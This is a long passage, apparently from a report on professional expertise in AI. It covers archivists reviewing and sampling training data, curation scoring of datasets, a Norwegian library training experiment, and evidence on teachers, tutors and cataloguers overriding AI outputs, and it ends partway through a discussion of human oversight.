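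OpenAI reported a similar exercise in August 2025, in *Collective alignment*. More than a thousand people around the world ranked possible answers to contentious requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI made the final decision, changing some passages and leaving others alone. A history teacher in the sample would have had the same influence as anyone else, which is reasonable for questions about politics or offence but less so for questions about teaching.

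Educators have had more effect through products and training data. ChatGPT's study mode guides students with questions and hints, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had written the mode's instructions with teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy. Students can switch the mode off. Google went further by including some of LearnLM's teaching data in the training of Gemini 2.0, one of its main models, and reported in 2025 that it had integrated LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5. No developer appears to have published a comparable example for archivists or curators.

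Google's decision gave educators' work a far wider reach than any single school product could. But the team had tied the teaching behaviour to written instructions so that it would not interfere with Gemini's other uses. That is a fair compromise for a model with many kinds of user, but somebody still has to ask for the teaching. A thirteen-year-old who asks an ordinary chatbot for an essay on the workhouse will probably get the essay without any teaching.

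## Reviewing training data: what archivists and curators can find

Suppose the essay company decides to train its model on the county archive's documents, as well as letting the tool search them. The archive offers 40,000 scanned pages, and the company asks the archivist to check them first. She begins by asking what the collection is for, because she can't say whether a page belongs in it until she knows.

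### A review from purpose to removal

The purpose has to be narrow enough to exclude some material. "Historical documents" would admit every page the archive has scanned. A purpose such as "Life in the county workhouse from 1838 to 1870, as officials and inmates described it, for pupils aged 11 to 14" would exclude many of those pages and make clear that the company needs inmates' accounts.

She then lists the sources and appraises each one as a whole. Her log might look like this.

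| Source | Pages | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the officials who ran the workhouse | 21,000 | Keep | Complete, but one-sided |
| Admission registers | 8,400 | Keep | Best record of who lived there; the 1849 register is lost |
| Inmates' letters | 600 | Keep, once volunteers have transcribed them | Software cannot read the handwriting |
| Typed index to the registers, made in 1974 | 4,000 | Leave out | Repeats the registers and adds copying errors |
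| Children's home files from the 1950s | 6,000 | Leave out | Outside the purpose, and the children may be alive |

The last two decisions remove a quarter of the pages, and she can make both after opening a handful of files.

Next she reads a sample from each source she has kept and compares the scans with the text the software extracted. In the registers, the clerk wrote a family's surname once and put "do.", short for "ditto", on the lines below. The software treated each "do." as an ordinary word, so most of the children's surnames are missing from the extracted text. An engineer could easily notice the odd word but might delete it as noise.

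A curator records what she leaves out as well as what she keeps. This is standard in data curation, a field with roots in libraries and archives that covers the care of data from planning to reuse. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, explain that curators follow a written appraisal policy when they select data, and later set a date to appraise it again. Many AI teams, by contrast, present a dataset's size as an achievement.

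The archivist also has to describe what is missing. Colavizza and Jaillant (2026), in *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists*, advise archives to state whether a digital collection is complete, partial or a sample, and to explain why anything is absent. They wrote the guidelines for FLAME, a project funded by the Archives and Records Association in the UK and Ireland. The guidelines are mainly for archives that want to use AI on their own holdings, but this advice suits training data equally well. The reason for a gap matters because the company could pay to scan unscanned pages but could not recover the 1849 register. If nobody notes the loss, the tool might tell a pupil that no one entered the workhouse that year. In an interview for OpenAIRE's *AI in Archives* (2026), Colavizza and Jaillant warned that AI may misrepresent an incomplete collection as comprehensive.

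Finally, the archivist and the company agree on who may request removal, on what grounds, and how quickly the company must act. The company can comply only if it can find every copy of a page. Colavizza and Jaillant recommend leaving the original files and folders untouched and making separate working copies whose file paths lead back to the original record. The company could then delete a page from the search tool the same day. Removing it from the model would require retraining, so the rules should specify whether a request can force retraining or has to wait for the next version.

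In practice, the archivist would move back and forth between these tasks. For example, she might return to the source list because of the ditto marks, to look for a register that someone has already transcribed by hand. *The craft and coordination of data curation* (2022) questions the common picture of curation as a fixed workflow.

### Three thousand documents out of a billion

At a minute a page, the archivist could read all 40,000 pages in about four months. She could not read a general-purpose model's training data this way, because one billion documents at a minute each would take about 1,900 years without a break, or more than 9,000 years of ordinary working weeks.

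She could read a random sample instead. If a share p of the documents contain a fault, each randomly drawn document has a 1 − p chance of being free of it, and n documents have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of all being free of it. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty document is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many documents she needs for a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, she needs three divided by p.

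| How common the fault is | Documents to read | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 50,000 hours |

A sample of 3,000 documents tests a dataset of a billion about as well as it tests one of a million, which greatly weakens the argument that there is too much text for anyone to review. But if an archivist reads 3,000 documents out of a billion and finds nothing wrong, the dataset could still contain close to a million faulty ones.

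The formula also holds only if the reader recognises the fault when it turns up. Someone who notices it half the time needs to read about 6,000 documents, and someone who doesn't know it is a fault will never find it. A reviewer looking for garbled text or abuse would pass the workhouse master's assurance that the bread was wholesome, because it is clean, grammatical English. An archivist would want to see the complaints filed next to it. If specialists are better reviewers than engineers, it is probably because they recognise faults like this one.

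Random sampling works badly when all the faults are in one place. Suppose one website supplies one document in every 10,000, and all of its documents are forgeries. A random sample of 3,000 documents has only a 26% chance of including any from that site. Someone with a list of the sources could find the problem by opening one document from each.

Archivists learned to review records in groups because of their backlogs. Records usually reach an archive in series, which are sets that one office created for one purpose, such as forty years of admission registers. An archivist who understands why the office kept them can open a few volumes and make one decision about the whole series. She can also briefly describe every series in a backlog, which is more useful to most readers than a perfect list of one series and nothing about the rest.

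On the web, the nearest thing to an archival series is a website. A dataset may draw on ten million websites, and reviewing one a minute without a break would still take 19 years, so a reviewer would have to check the largest few thousand and sample the rest. Judging material by group also fails when the group is mixed. A box of routine invoices may contain the only surviving letter from an inmate, and a website that hosts millions of people's blogs has no single author or purpose to judge.

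### How four datasets chose their text

Desai and colleagues compared the selection rules of four well-known datasets for training language models. One is WebText, the collection of web pages linked from Reddit that was used to train GPT-2, and the other three are more recent.

| | WebText | The Pile | ROOTS | Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | OpenAI | Volunteers who later formed EleutherAI, a non-profit | BigScience, a workshop of over 1,000 researchers | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit |
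| Languages | English | English | 59 | English |
| Size in terabytes | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Quality | Pages whose Reddit link had at least 3 "karma" points | Standard software for web pages; no filter on other sources | Rules against repetition, page code and pages written for search engines | Rules, some taken from earlier datasets |
| Offensive language | Blocklist | Mostly described, not removed | Removed documents with a high share of flagged words | Different filters for each source |
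| Privacy | Not covered in public documents | Stressed that the data were already public | Removed email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses | Removed email and IP addresses and phone numbers; accepts removal requests |
| Documentation | List of the most common sites | Some detail on each part | Many decisions explained, with a search tool | Many decisions explained, with code |

WebText is the only one of the four that relied throughout on people's opinions of individual pages. Reddit users appraised the pages without knowing it, by sharing links. OpenAI also removed Wikipedia articles because they appeared in the data it planned to use for testing. Anyone who noticed the gap without knowing the reason might take it for a judgement on Wikipedia's quality.

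The Pile's approach to offensive language is the closest to an archivist's. An archive would normally keep a workhouse report that called inmates "imbeciles" and describe it accurately, because historians need to know what officials wrote. Readers see that description next to the report, but a model may learn the word without the warning the description gives. Copying archival practice could therefore make a product worse for a thirteen-year-old. The company would have to decide whether the collection was for historians to study or for a model to imitate.

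Only Dolma lets people request the removal of their personal information. The histories of the other datasets suggest that a removal rule has to exist before release. OpenAI never published WebText, but other people rebuilt it as OpenWebText, and The Pile then included that copy. The Pile later disappeared from the web after a copyright complaint about Books3, one of its parts, yet researchers still use it widely. If the archivist's 1974 index had gone into a public dataset, its copying errors would probably still be circulating long after the archive withdrew the index.

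### What the filters threw away

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested the quality filter that OpenAI developed for GPT-3 on articles from American student newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, so articles by pupils in poor rural districts were more likely to be classed as low quality.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a dataset that Google made from a 2019 copy of the web. Google had dropped every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude phrases as people typed. It included "sex", so one sentence could get a page of medical advice removed. The researchers compared C4 with a version made without the list and found that the list removed documents in African American and Hispanic-aligned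 English at higher rates than documents in white-aligned English, and that it was especially likely to remove pages mentioning gay and lesbian people.

A sample of the discarded pages would have revealed much of this. If one discarded page in a hundred was medical advice, a sample of 300, which takes five hours to read, would very probably have included at least one. Reviewers can't find such a fault from the finished dataset alone, because the evidence is in the discarded pages.

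However, researchers in language technology found both problems, by running the filters on large numbers of documents and comparing the results. An archivist reading pages one at a time could not have measured the difference between dialects. Engineers can also discover some over-filtering from their models' scores. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* cites work from 2021 in which aggressive use of the GPT-3 filter made models perform worse on later tasks, though those scores would not have shown whose writing had been removed.

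Later datasets used less blunt rules. The makers of ROOTS measured the share of flagged words in each document, with separate lists for different languages, so a single flagged word no longer excluded a page. The 2022 version of OSCAR, a multilingual web dataset, used a list of about 3.7 million web addresses instead of a list of words, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). Schools commonly use the list to control internet access, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week.

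Filtering by a list of sites resembles an archivist's judgement of a series, and it would keep the page of medical advice. But it handles mixed groups badly, because the list includes some social networks that host all kinds of writing. The latest of these examples is from 2024, and the companies behind many of today's leading models do not publish their filters in enough detail for outsiders to check whether those filters have the same problems.

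### Scoring the documentation

Bhardwaj and colleagues turned curators' principles into a scoring sheet for datasets. They tried it on 25 that researchers had presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2021 and 2023. The final version had 19 criteria in five groups:

- scope, including why the team made the dataset
- ethics and reflection, including consent and environmental cost
- how the team collected, processed and labelled the data
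- data quality, including whether the data are authentic and representative
- data management, including whether others can find and reuse the data

Three reviewers scored each dataset, first as pass or fail against a minimum standard and then as "none", "partial" or "full" against a higher one. Agreement between reviewers ranged from 0.45 to 0.89 across the datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reviewers disagreed on 32% of scores in the training round, then on 25%, 23% and finally 7%. In the final round, they could read each other's comments and change their scores, which probably explains part of the drop. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better scoring sheet and how much from practice.

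Some disagreements came from words that mean different things in archival work and computing. Archivists call a record reliable if it can stand for the facts it describes, while in computing something is reliable if it keeps working. When the reviewers scored RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, on the higher standard for reliability, one gave "none", one "partial" and one "full". The reviewer who gave "full" cited its permanent identifier and maintenance plan, which are useful but don't show that the text can stand for the facts it describes.

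None of the three reviewers had a background in digital curation. Two were doctoral students in computer science, and the third was a graduate student who had worked as a data scientist. The study therefore supports the view that technical people can learn to apply archivists' criteria, given training and a glossary. It also illustrates how someone can fill in an archivist's form conscientiously but misunderstand what the archivist was asking.

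A follow-up, *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), raised the total to 60 datasets and cut the criteria to 18. For the last 30 datasets, the median agreement between reviewers was 0.90, again after discussion. The best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum criteria and the worst met 39%. Every team explained its dataset's purpose, but none measured the dataset's environmental footprint or stated how their own backgrounds and assumptions might have shaped the data.

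Documentation did not improve over the three years, although the conference had tightened its rules. The median dataset passed 78% of the minimum criteria in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. With only about ten datasets a year, the decline may be due to chance. A sceptical engineer could also object to some of the criteria, since a team can understand its own assumptions without publishing a statement about them.

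AI researchers still document their datasets better than some other scientists do. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared dataset papers at NeurIPS with those in journals that publish scientific data. About 65% of the NeurIPS papers explained where their data might not generalise, compared with 8% of the journal papers, and 58% discussed social concerns, compared with 12%. NeurIPS encourages authors to attach documentation, and this may well help, but the two groups of papers also differ in subject and purpose.

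Reviewers took between 35 minutes and two hours to score a dataset, averaging about an hour in the later rounds. The conference received 987 submissions to this track in 2023. If two reviewers each spent an hour on every submission, they would need about 2,000 hours in total, a little more than one full-time job for a year. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a dedicated documentation reviewer, which seems affordable for a conference of that size. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) uses a language model to apply a similar scoring sheet to papers from several conferences, alongside 100 papers that people scored by hand. That would cost very little, but a model can assess only what the dataset's makers wrote down, so it can't find material they forgot to mention.

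### Whether anyone uses it

Libraries and museums have their own version of these documents in *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (Lee, 2022). It lists questions for teams that apply machine learning to digitised collections, and Lee suggests publishing the answers with the finished project. Lee was worried about teams that overlook how scanning affects a model's results, start without a plan for maintaining the system, or use machine learning only because their institution wants to be seen using it. Lee developed the checklist on five existing projects, including Lee's own search tool for historic newspapers, Newspaper Navigator, and revised it after each one. This tested whether the questions fitted real projects, but could not show whether answering them would change what a team builds.

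The best evidence for this is a small experiment with engineers. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 people who worked with machine learning a fictional job, in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted a system that could recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour from people's faces. Everyone received the same 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Boyd also gave 11 of them, chosen at random, a datasheet describing how the dataset's makers had collected the pictures. All 23 participants talked aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned what to do.

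The engineers who had the datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often. Boyd assigned it at random, so it probably caused the difference, although the groups were small. The datasheet disclosed that the pictures came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people photographed had not necessarily agreed to this use. The experiment suggests that a written warning helps engineers notice a problem, which is encouraging for an archivist who writes a careful note about the missing letters. It doesn't show that the engineers would then collect better pictures or refuse the job.

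There is even less evidence for the FLAME guidelines. Colavizza and Jaillant ask archives to choose measures for each project, such as the share of AI-drafted catalogue descriptions that archivists accept with minor edits. They also list conditions to meet before launch, including documented gaps and a plan for people to check the outputs. They advise archives that can't meet most of these conditions to spend money on preparation before trying another tool. The advice is sensible, and an archive could use the measures to find out whether it works, but the guidelines report no such results.

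### Library texts and model performance

Norway has directly tested how a library's collection affects a language model. In late 2023, Norwegian publishers asked for payment if developers used their books to train AI, and the government told the National Library to find out what the books were worth. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

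The team made two collections of text. The first had about 40 billion words from web pages, government reports, out-of-copyright books and other material that developers can get fairly easily. The second had about 82 billion words: all of the first collection, books and newspapers under publishers' control, and some extra foreign text to keep the balance of languages. They trained one model from scratch on each collection, with the same settings and amount of training, and tested both on 28 tasks in Norwegian, such as translation, summarising and answering questions.

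The model trained with the library's texts scored 6.73% higher on average. The team then trained nine copies of the weaker model further, each on a different part of the publishers' material. The table compares some of their results with those of the original.

| Texts added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
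| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

The nine copies had more training than the model they were compared with, which may explain part of each gain. Comparing the nine with each other is fairer, and it suggests that the kind of text matters a good deal, since newspapers helped much more than novels. But the tests covered little that novels would help with, and the model trained on fiction produced the most varied writing. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and of understanding plots. A librarian who relied on the average score would discard the novels, which might be a mistake if the library later wanted a model that could talk about literature.

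The gains from adding the publishers' texts nearly vanished when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of training a model from scratch. One explanation is that a model already trained on a lot of text gains less from additional text. Another is that Mistral's developer had already used similar books, which the team couldn't check because the developer had not disclosed its training data. Further training on examples of how to follow instructions also narrowed the gap between the models trained with and without the library's texts.

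Both findings matter to the essay company, which is adapting another firm's model. The company's 40,000 pages are unlikely to improve the model's general English. They might teach it about one workhouse, but the Norwegian tests did not measure that kind of local knowledge. The company may get more from the archivist's work by using the cleaned and catalogued pages in the search tool, where pupils can open a document and see who wrote it.

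The Norwegian experiment also tests the library's holdings more than librarians' judgement. The law requires publishers to deposit copies, so the National Library has digitised nearly every book in Norwegian, good or bad. Cataloguing helped the team separate translations from original works, but many books were not labelled as fiction or non-fiction, so the team trained software to sort them with 98% accuracy. The team did not test appraisal, which would mean comparing a model trained on texts that librarians had chosen with one trained on the same number of words that engineers had chosen by rule.

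### Comparing archivists with engineers

There is good evidence that curators' methods can expose poor documentation, and some evidence that documentation makes engineers more alert. There is much less evidence that either produces a better model. Nobody seems to have given specialists and engineers the same training data and counted what each group found.

Researchers could make such a comparison without much difficulty. They could take 3,000 documents from a historical collection and plant known faults in them, much as Boyd planted an imbalance in the photographs. Some faults would be technical, such as repeated pages and damaged text. Spotting others would require knowledge of records, such as a reply separated from the complaint it answered, or a copy described as an original. Archivists and engineers would review the documents separately and then in mixed pairs, with the same time and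 instructions. Archivists would probably find more of the faults that require knowledge of records, and engineers more of the technical ones. The useful result would be the number of faults that the mixed pairs found but two engineers had missed. At one document a minute, each reviewer would need about 50 hours.

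## Overriding AI outputs: when professional judgement improves results

The essay tool will still make mistakes once pupils use it, however carefully the archivist and the teacher check its objective and data. Somebody then has to decide whether to change its output, and their corrections can introduce new mistakes.

### Four kinds of override

A school might arrange the four main kinds of override as follows.

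| Override | Who acts | Trigger | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one output | The teacher | A comment is wrong, or wrong for this pupil | Before the pupil's next draft | Both versions and a reason |
| Approving before release | The teacher or a trained tutor | Every comment, or every comment of a risky type | Before the pupil sees it | Who approved it, and what they changed |
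| Switching off a feature | The teacher for her class, the head for the school | The same fault keeps appearing | The same day | What is off, why, and who may turn it back on |
| Withdrawing the system | The school, the county or the company | A fault that nobody can isolate, or evidence that pupils are learning less | Suspension at once, a decision within days | The evidence, the decision and the pupils affected |

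Correcting a single comment takes little effort but doesn't fix the cause, so thirty teachers may each correct the same confusion between two workhouses. Approving comments before release keeps bad ones from pupils but delays the good ones. Switching off a feature also removes its good comments, so it makes most sense when a fault is common or when the teacher can't tell which comments are affected.

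A school that withdraws the whole system needs a replacement, which may be worse. The school can let a teacher override the system's outputs for her own class, but its power to review or stop the system more widely usually depends on its contract. Retiring a trained model depends on separate terms for the data.

### When a correction helps

Suppose an AI makes errors at rate e and a reviewer checks every output. She fixes a share d of the errors and spoils a share f of the outputs that were correct. The errors she misses are e(1 − d) of all outputs, and the errors she creates are (1 − e)f, so the final error rate is:

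e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 comments for pupils, 100 of them wrong, and a teacher reviews them and corrects 60 of the errors, leaving 40. If she also spoils 5% of the 900 good comments, she adds 45 errors, and the error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. If she spoils 8%, she adds 72 errors and the rate rises to 11.2%, so the pupils would have been better off without her review.

Review reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of good outputs that she spoils. The table shows the largest share of good outputs she can spoil before she introduces more errors than she corrects, assuming she catches 60% of the errors in every case.

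| AI's error rate | Largest share of good outputs she can spoil |
|---|---|
| 30% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |

A reviewer has to become more careful as the AI improves. A school that had teachers check a weak model's comments might find two years later that the same teachers, working in the same way, were making a better model's comments worse.

The formula counts all errors equally, though they often differ in severity. If the teacher catches invented documents and introduces only clumsy sentences, the review may be worthwhile even at 11.2%. In that example she fixes 60 errors and creates 72, so she does more good than harm if the average error she fixes is more than 1.2 times as bad as the average error she creates.

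Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers d. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it. A teacher would make a commission error if she approved a comment that dated a letter to 1847 when the scan beside it showed 1874. Experts are susceptible too. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

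People can also override too readily, which raises f. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In contrast, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

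### Graders who did the work again

Some reviewers avoid automation bias by ignoring the AI's answer and doing the whole task themselves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observed this in four workshops of three people each. Two groups came from computer science and two from psychology, and all 12 participants had marked students' work in their own subject.

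Each group received 41 answers to each of two exercises, with the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had awarded. The participants had 20 minutes to check the AI's marking, about 15 seconds an answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer and asked them to think about how they would do the job in future.

Most participants first marked every answer themselves and compared their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they couldn't finish and that this saved no effort, because they still had to read and assess everything. Some felt useless, bored or frustrated. One participant looked for errors in answers with full marks, which seemed the quickest way to find them, and then felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the rest of the group.

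In a second session, the groups designed paper versions of a better screen. Their proposals included:

- no "accept" button for each test, because it invites people to re-mark every one
- sorting by the AI's confidence, or grouping the borderline cases where one point decides whether a student passes
- finding errors first and fixing them later, as separate tasks
- asking the AI to mark an answer again, instead of changing the mark by hand
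- reminders to take a break or stop after a set time

Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying and produced 12 points for designers to consider. Some of the points conflict. For example, participants wanted to talk to the AI as a colleague, and one group gave it the form of a dancing penguin, but the researchers warn that a humanlike AI could make overseers rely on it too much.

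The workshops are good evidence that people go back to doing their old job when nobody explains the new one. They don't show how many errors the participants caught, or whether the redesigned screens would have helped them catch more. Re-marking is also a sensible way to form an independent opinion, and might well give the highest d for anyone who has time. A teacher could mark five essays from each class before she sees the tool's comments, then use the differences between her marking and the tool's to decide what to look for in the other twenty-five.

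### Tutors who edited an AI's messages

The best evidence on approving AI outputs before release comes from a trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Google and the mathematics platform Eedi ran it with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, Google's LearnLM model drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

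The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% when it includes drafts in which they altered only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. When they made a change, the median edit altered 59 characters.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
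| Pupil eventually answered a question on the topic correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Pupil got the first question of the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The two kinds of tutoring were about equally good at fixing the immediate problem. On the next topic, supervised LearnLM sessions led by 5.5 percentage points (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4), with an estimated 93.6% probability that the advantage was real.

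The result supports combining LearnLM with a tutor, but it doesn't show what the tutor added, because no pupils used LearnLM unsupervised. The edits may have improved the lessons, made no difference or made them slightly worse. The trial also had no group in which engineers supervised the messages.

A later review of the messages that tutors had changed found no harmful content and only five factual errors. In terms of factual accuracy alone, the tutors had almost nothing to gain by intervening. If more than five of their 926 changes had introduced a factual mistake, the messages would have become less accurate overall. Five is a minimum, however, because a review of changed messages would probably not reveal errors that tutors had approved.

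The tutors made 44.3% of their edits to adjust the pace, typically because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. Another 19.5% changed the tone or made a message more personal. One tutor wanted to greet a pupil she had already helped twice, which LearnLM could not do because it had no information about earlier sessions.

An engineer who counted only false statements as errors would put the error rate at about 0.1% and conclude that the tutors were wasting their time, while a teacher who also counted badly timed questions would put it far higher. The value of professional review therefore depends on who decides what counts as an error. The teacher's definition isn't necessarily right, since a pupil who wants to stop answering questions may have understood the topic or may just be tired of it. The platform could test this by randomly sending pupils either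 the draft or the tutor's edited version and comparing how they did on the next topic.

Three of the five tutors whom the researchers interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's questions, and 82.4% of all the tutors chose the ability to help several pupils at once as its most useful feature. That ability would appeal to a school with few tutors, but it could also lower d, because a tutor who supervises six conversations has less time to think about each draft.

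### Cataloguers and the 95% threshold

The Library of Congress tried to set its standard for automation before deciding how much to automate. In 2022 it began to test whether AI could write catalogue records for a backlog of ebooks that lacked them. Abigail Potter, from its innovation team, and Caroline Saccucci, who ran a cataloguing division, led the project together. The initial budget was $250,000, and about 12 cataloguers took part in the testing, according to *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books* (Schumann, Kühler and Mergel, 2026).

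The first experiment used about 23,000 ebooks that already had records, so the team could compare the AI's entries with the cataloguers'. The library set a threshold of 95% on F1, a measure that falls when a model suggests wrong entries or misses right ones. In the interview *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (Library of Congress, 2024), Saccucci said that only the library's own control numbers had reached the threshold. On subject headings, large language models scored 26% and Annif, a tool from the National Library of Finland, scored 35%.

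Other reports from the project give higher figures for the easy fields. In Saccucci and Potter's summary of the first experiment, accuracy was over 95% for identifiers, authors and titles, and under 30% for genre. *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* (Saccucci and Potter, 2025) reports up to 99% for titles and authors and below 50% for subjects and genres. The figures come from different measures and phases, but all show the same gap. An author's name is printed in the book, whereas a cataloguer has to choose subjects from about 450,000 possible headings. Half of the headings in the first set of training records appeared only once.

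In the second experiment, cataloguers marked each suggested subject as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong. The Library of Congress's *Toward Piloting Computational Description* summarises the roughly 250 comments they left on the wrong ones. Some headings had their parts in the wrong order. Others lacked a place name, or named a place that only part of the book covered. These comments are far more useful to an engineer than a score of 26%, because simple rules could fix several of the faults.

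According to the same presentation, human cataloguers often agree with each other on subjects less than half the time, so a cataloguer scored against a colleague would probably fail the 95% test too. Some of the AI's apparent errors may be headings that another cataloguer would have accepted, and some corrections may replace one reasonable heading with another. The library could find out how often this happens by asking two cataloguers to describe the same books independently and scoring the AI against both.

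The library concluded that no current tool was good enough to run without review. The results suggest a different kind of override for each field. Staff could check a sample of titles, while a cataloguer could choose every subject from a list of suggestions. The prototypes did roughly this for subjects, showing related headings from the official list so that cataloguers could pick one. The published results don't show whether AI suggestions improved cataloguers' records or how much time the suggestions saved. A third phase, which began in August 2024, was meant to test the methods in real cataloguing work.

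Most of these scores date from 2022 to 2024, and current models would probably do better. Cataloguers would still disagree with each other, though, and if the models made few errors, the library would have to watch more closely for corrections that made good records worse.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The tutors and cataloguers could reject individual messages or headings. In August 2020, England abandoned a grading system after it had produced results for the whole country. The system was a statistical procedure rather than a trained AI model, but its withdrawal is one of the largest cases of professional judgement overriding an algorithm.

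Exams were cancelled in summer 2020 because of the pandemic. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, according to its *Executive summary* (2020). Schools also ranked their pupils. The exam boards then combined these judgements with data on each school's past results and on the year group's attainment, according to JCQ's *UK standards have been maintained and top grades A\*-A rise* (2020). A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore lose a grade because of how earlier pupils had done.

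Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that the procedure had changed 41.3% of teachers' grades in the A-level results released on 13 August. It lowered 39.1% and raised about 2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but Research Professional News reported that 3.3% of grades fell by two and 0.2% by three or more. Ofqual argued that leaving the teachers' grades unchanged would have undermined confidence in the results.

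Four days later, Ofqual announced that each pupil would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020) shows how much this affected the top two grades, A-star and A.

| Basis for the grades | Share at A-star or A |
|---|---|
| Exams in 2019 | 25.2% |
| Algorithm in 2020 | 27.6% |
| Teachers' grades in 2020 | 37.7% |

Under the new rule, the final share had to be at least 37.7%, so it rose by at least 12.5 percentage points in a year. About 50% more pupils got the top grades, and it is very unlikely that they had all improved that much in their subjects.

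Generous teachers are one explanation for the rise in results, but the question they were asked may also have contributed. Suppose ten pupils each have a 60% chance of an A and a 40% chance of a B. A teacher who honestly gives each pupil's most likely grade will award ten As, although only about six of the pupils would have got one in the exam. Giving the most likely grade also lowers results for pupils whose chance of an A is just under half, so it can't explain the whole rise unless teachers were also somewhat optimistic.

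Nobody can calculate e, d or f for this case because the pupils never sat the exams. The algorithm kept national results close to those of earlier years, which was one of its main purposes. Teachers knew more about individual pupils, and some pupils the algorithm marked down surely deserved the higher grade. Taking the higher of the two grades corrected these cases, but it could not correct a grade that was too generous. The override was probably fairer to the pupils the algorithm had harmed, and less fair to anyone competing with them with an exam grade from another year.

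Checking selected cases before publication might have worked better than either extreme. Roughly 25,000 results fell by two or more grades, which is a lot to review but far fewer than the total of more than 700,000. Schools could have sent evidence for those pupils first. The great majority of reductions would still have stood, and pupils who had lost a university place over a single grade might not have been satisfied.

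### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Green worries mainly that people will adopt a flawed system because somebody has promised to check it. Green examined 41 laws, official guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 rely on human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that research gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to work. Officials and vendors can still point to the human reviewer when someone asks whether the algorithm is accurate or should exist.

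The promise of oversight can also shift the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they chose to use the system.

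Another of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's prediction of reoffending when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the prediction. Green argues that a prediction is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it must be good enough to justify the change.

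A school could make the same mistake with the essay tool. Its governors might reject a product that sometimes invents documents, then accept it once the company says a teacher will approve every comment. If each of thirty essays gets four comments, the teacher has 120 to approve. At a minute each, this takes two hours, which may be longer than she used to spend marking the essays. At the workshop's pace of 15 seconds each, it takes half an hour, but she will probably miss many errors.

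Defenders of oversight have four main replies.

Green accepts that training reduces automation bias but cites evidence that some bias remains. Reviewers may still need some technical knowledge. One person on the Library of Congress project told Schumann and colleagues that they wished they had understood what machine learning was when testing began. A school could also train teachers on comments with planted mistakes, which would show how many errors each teacher catches.

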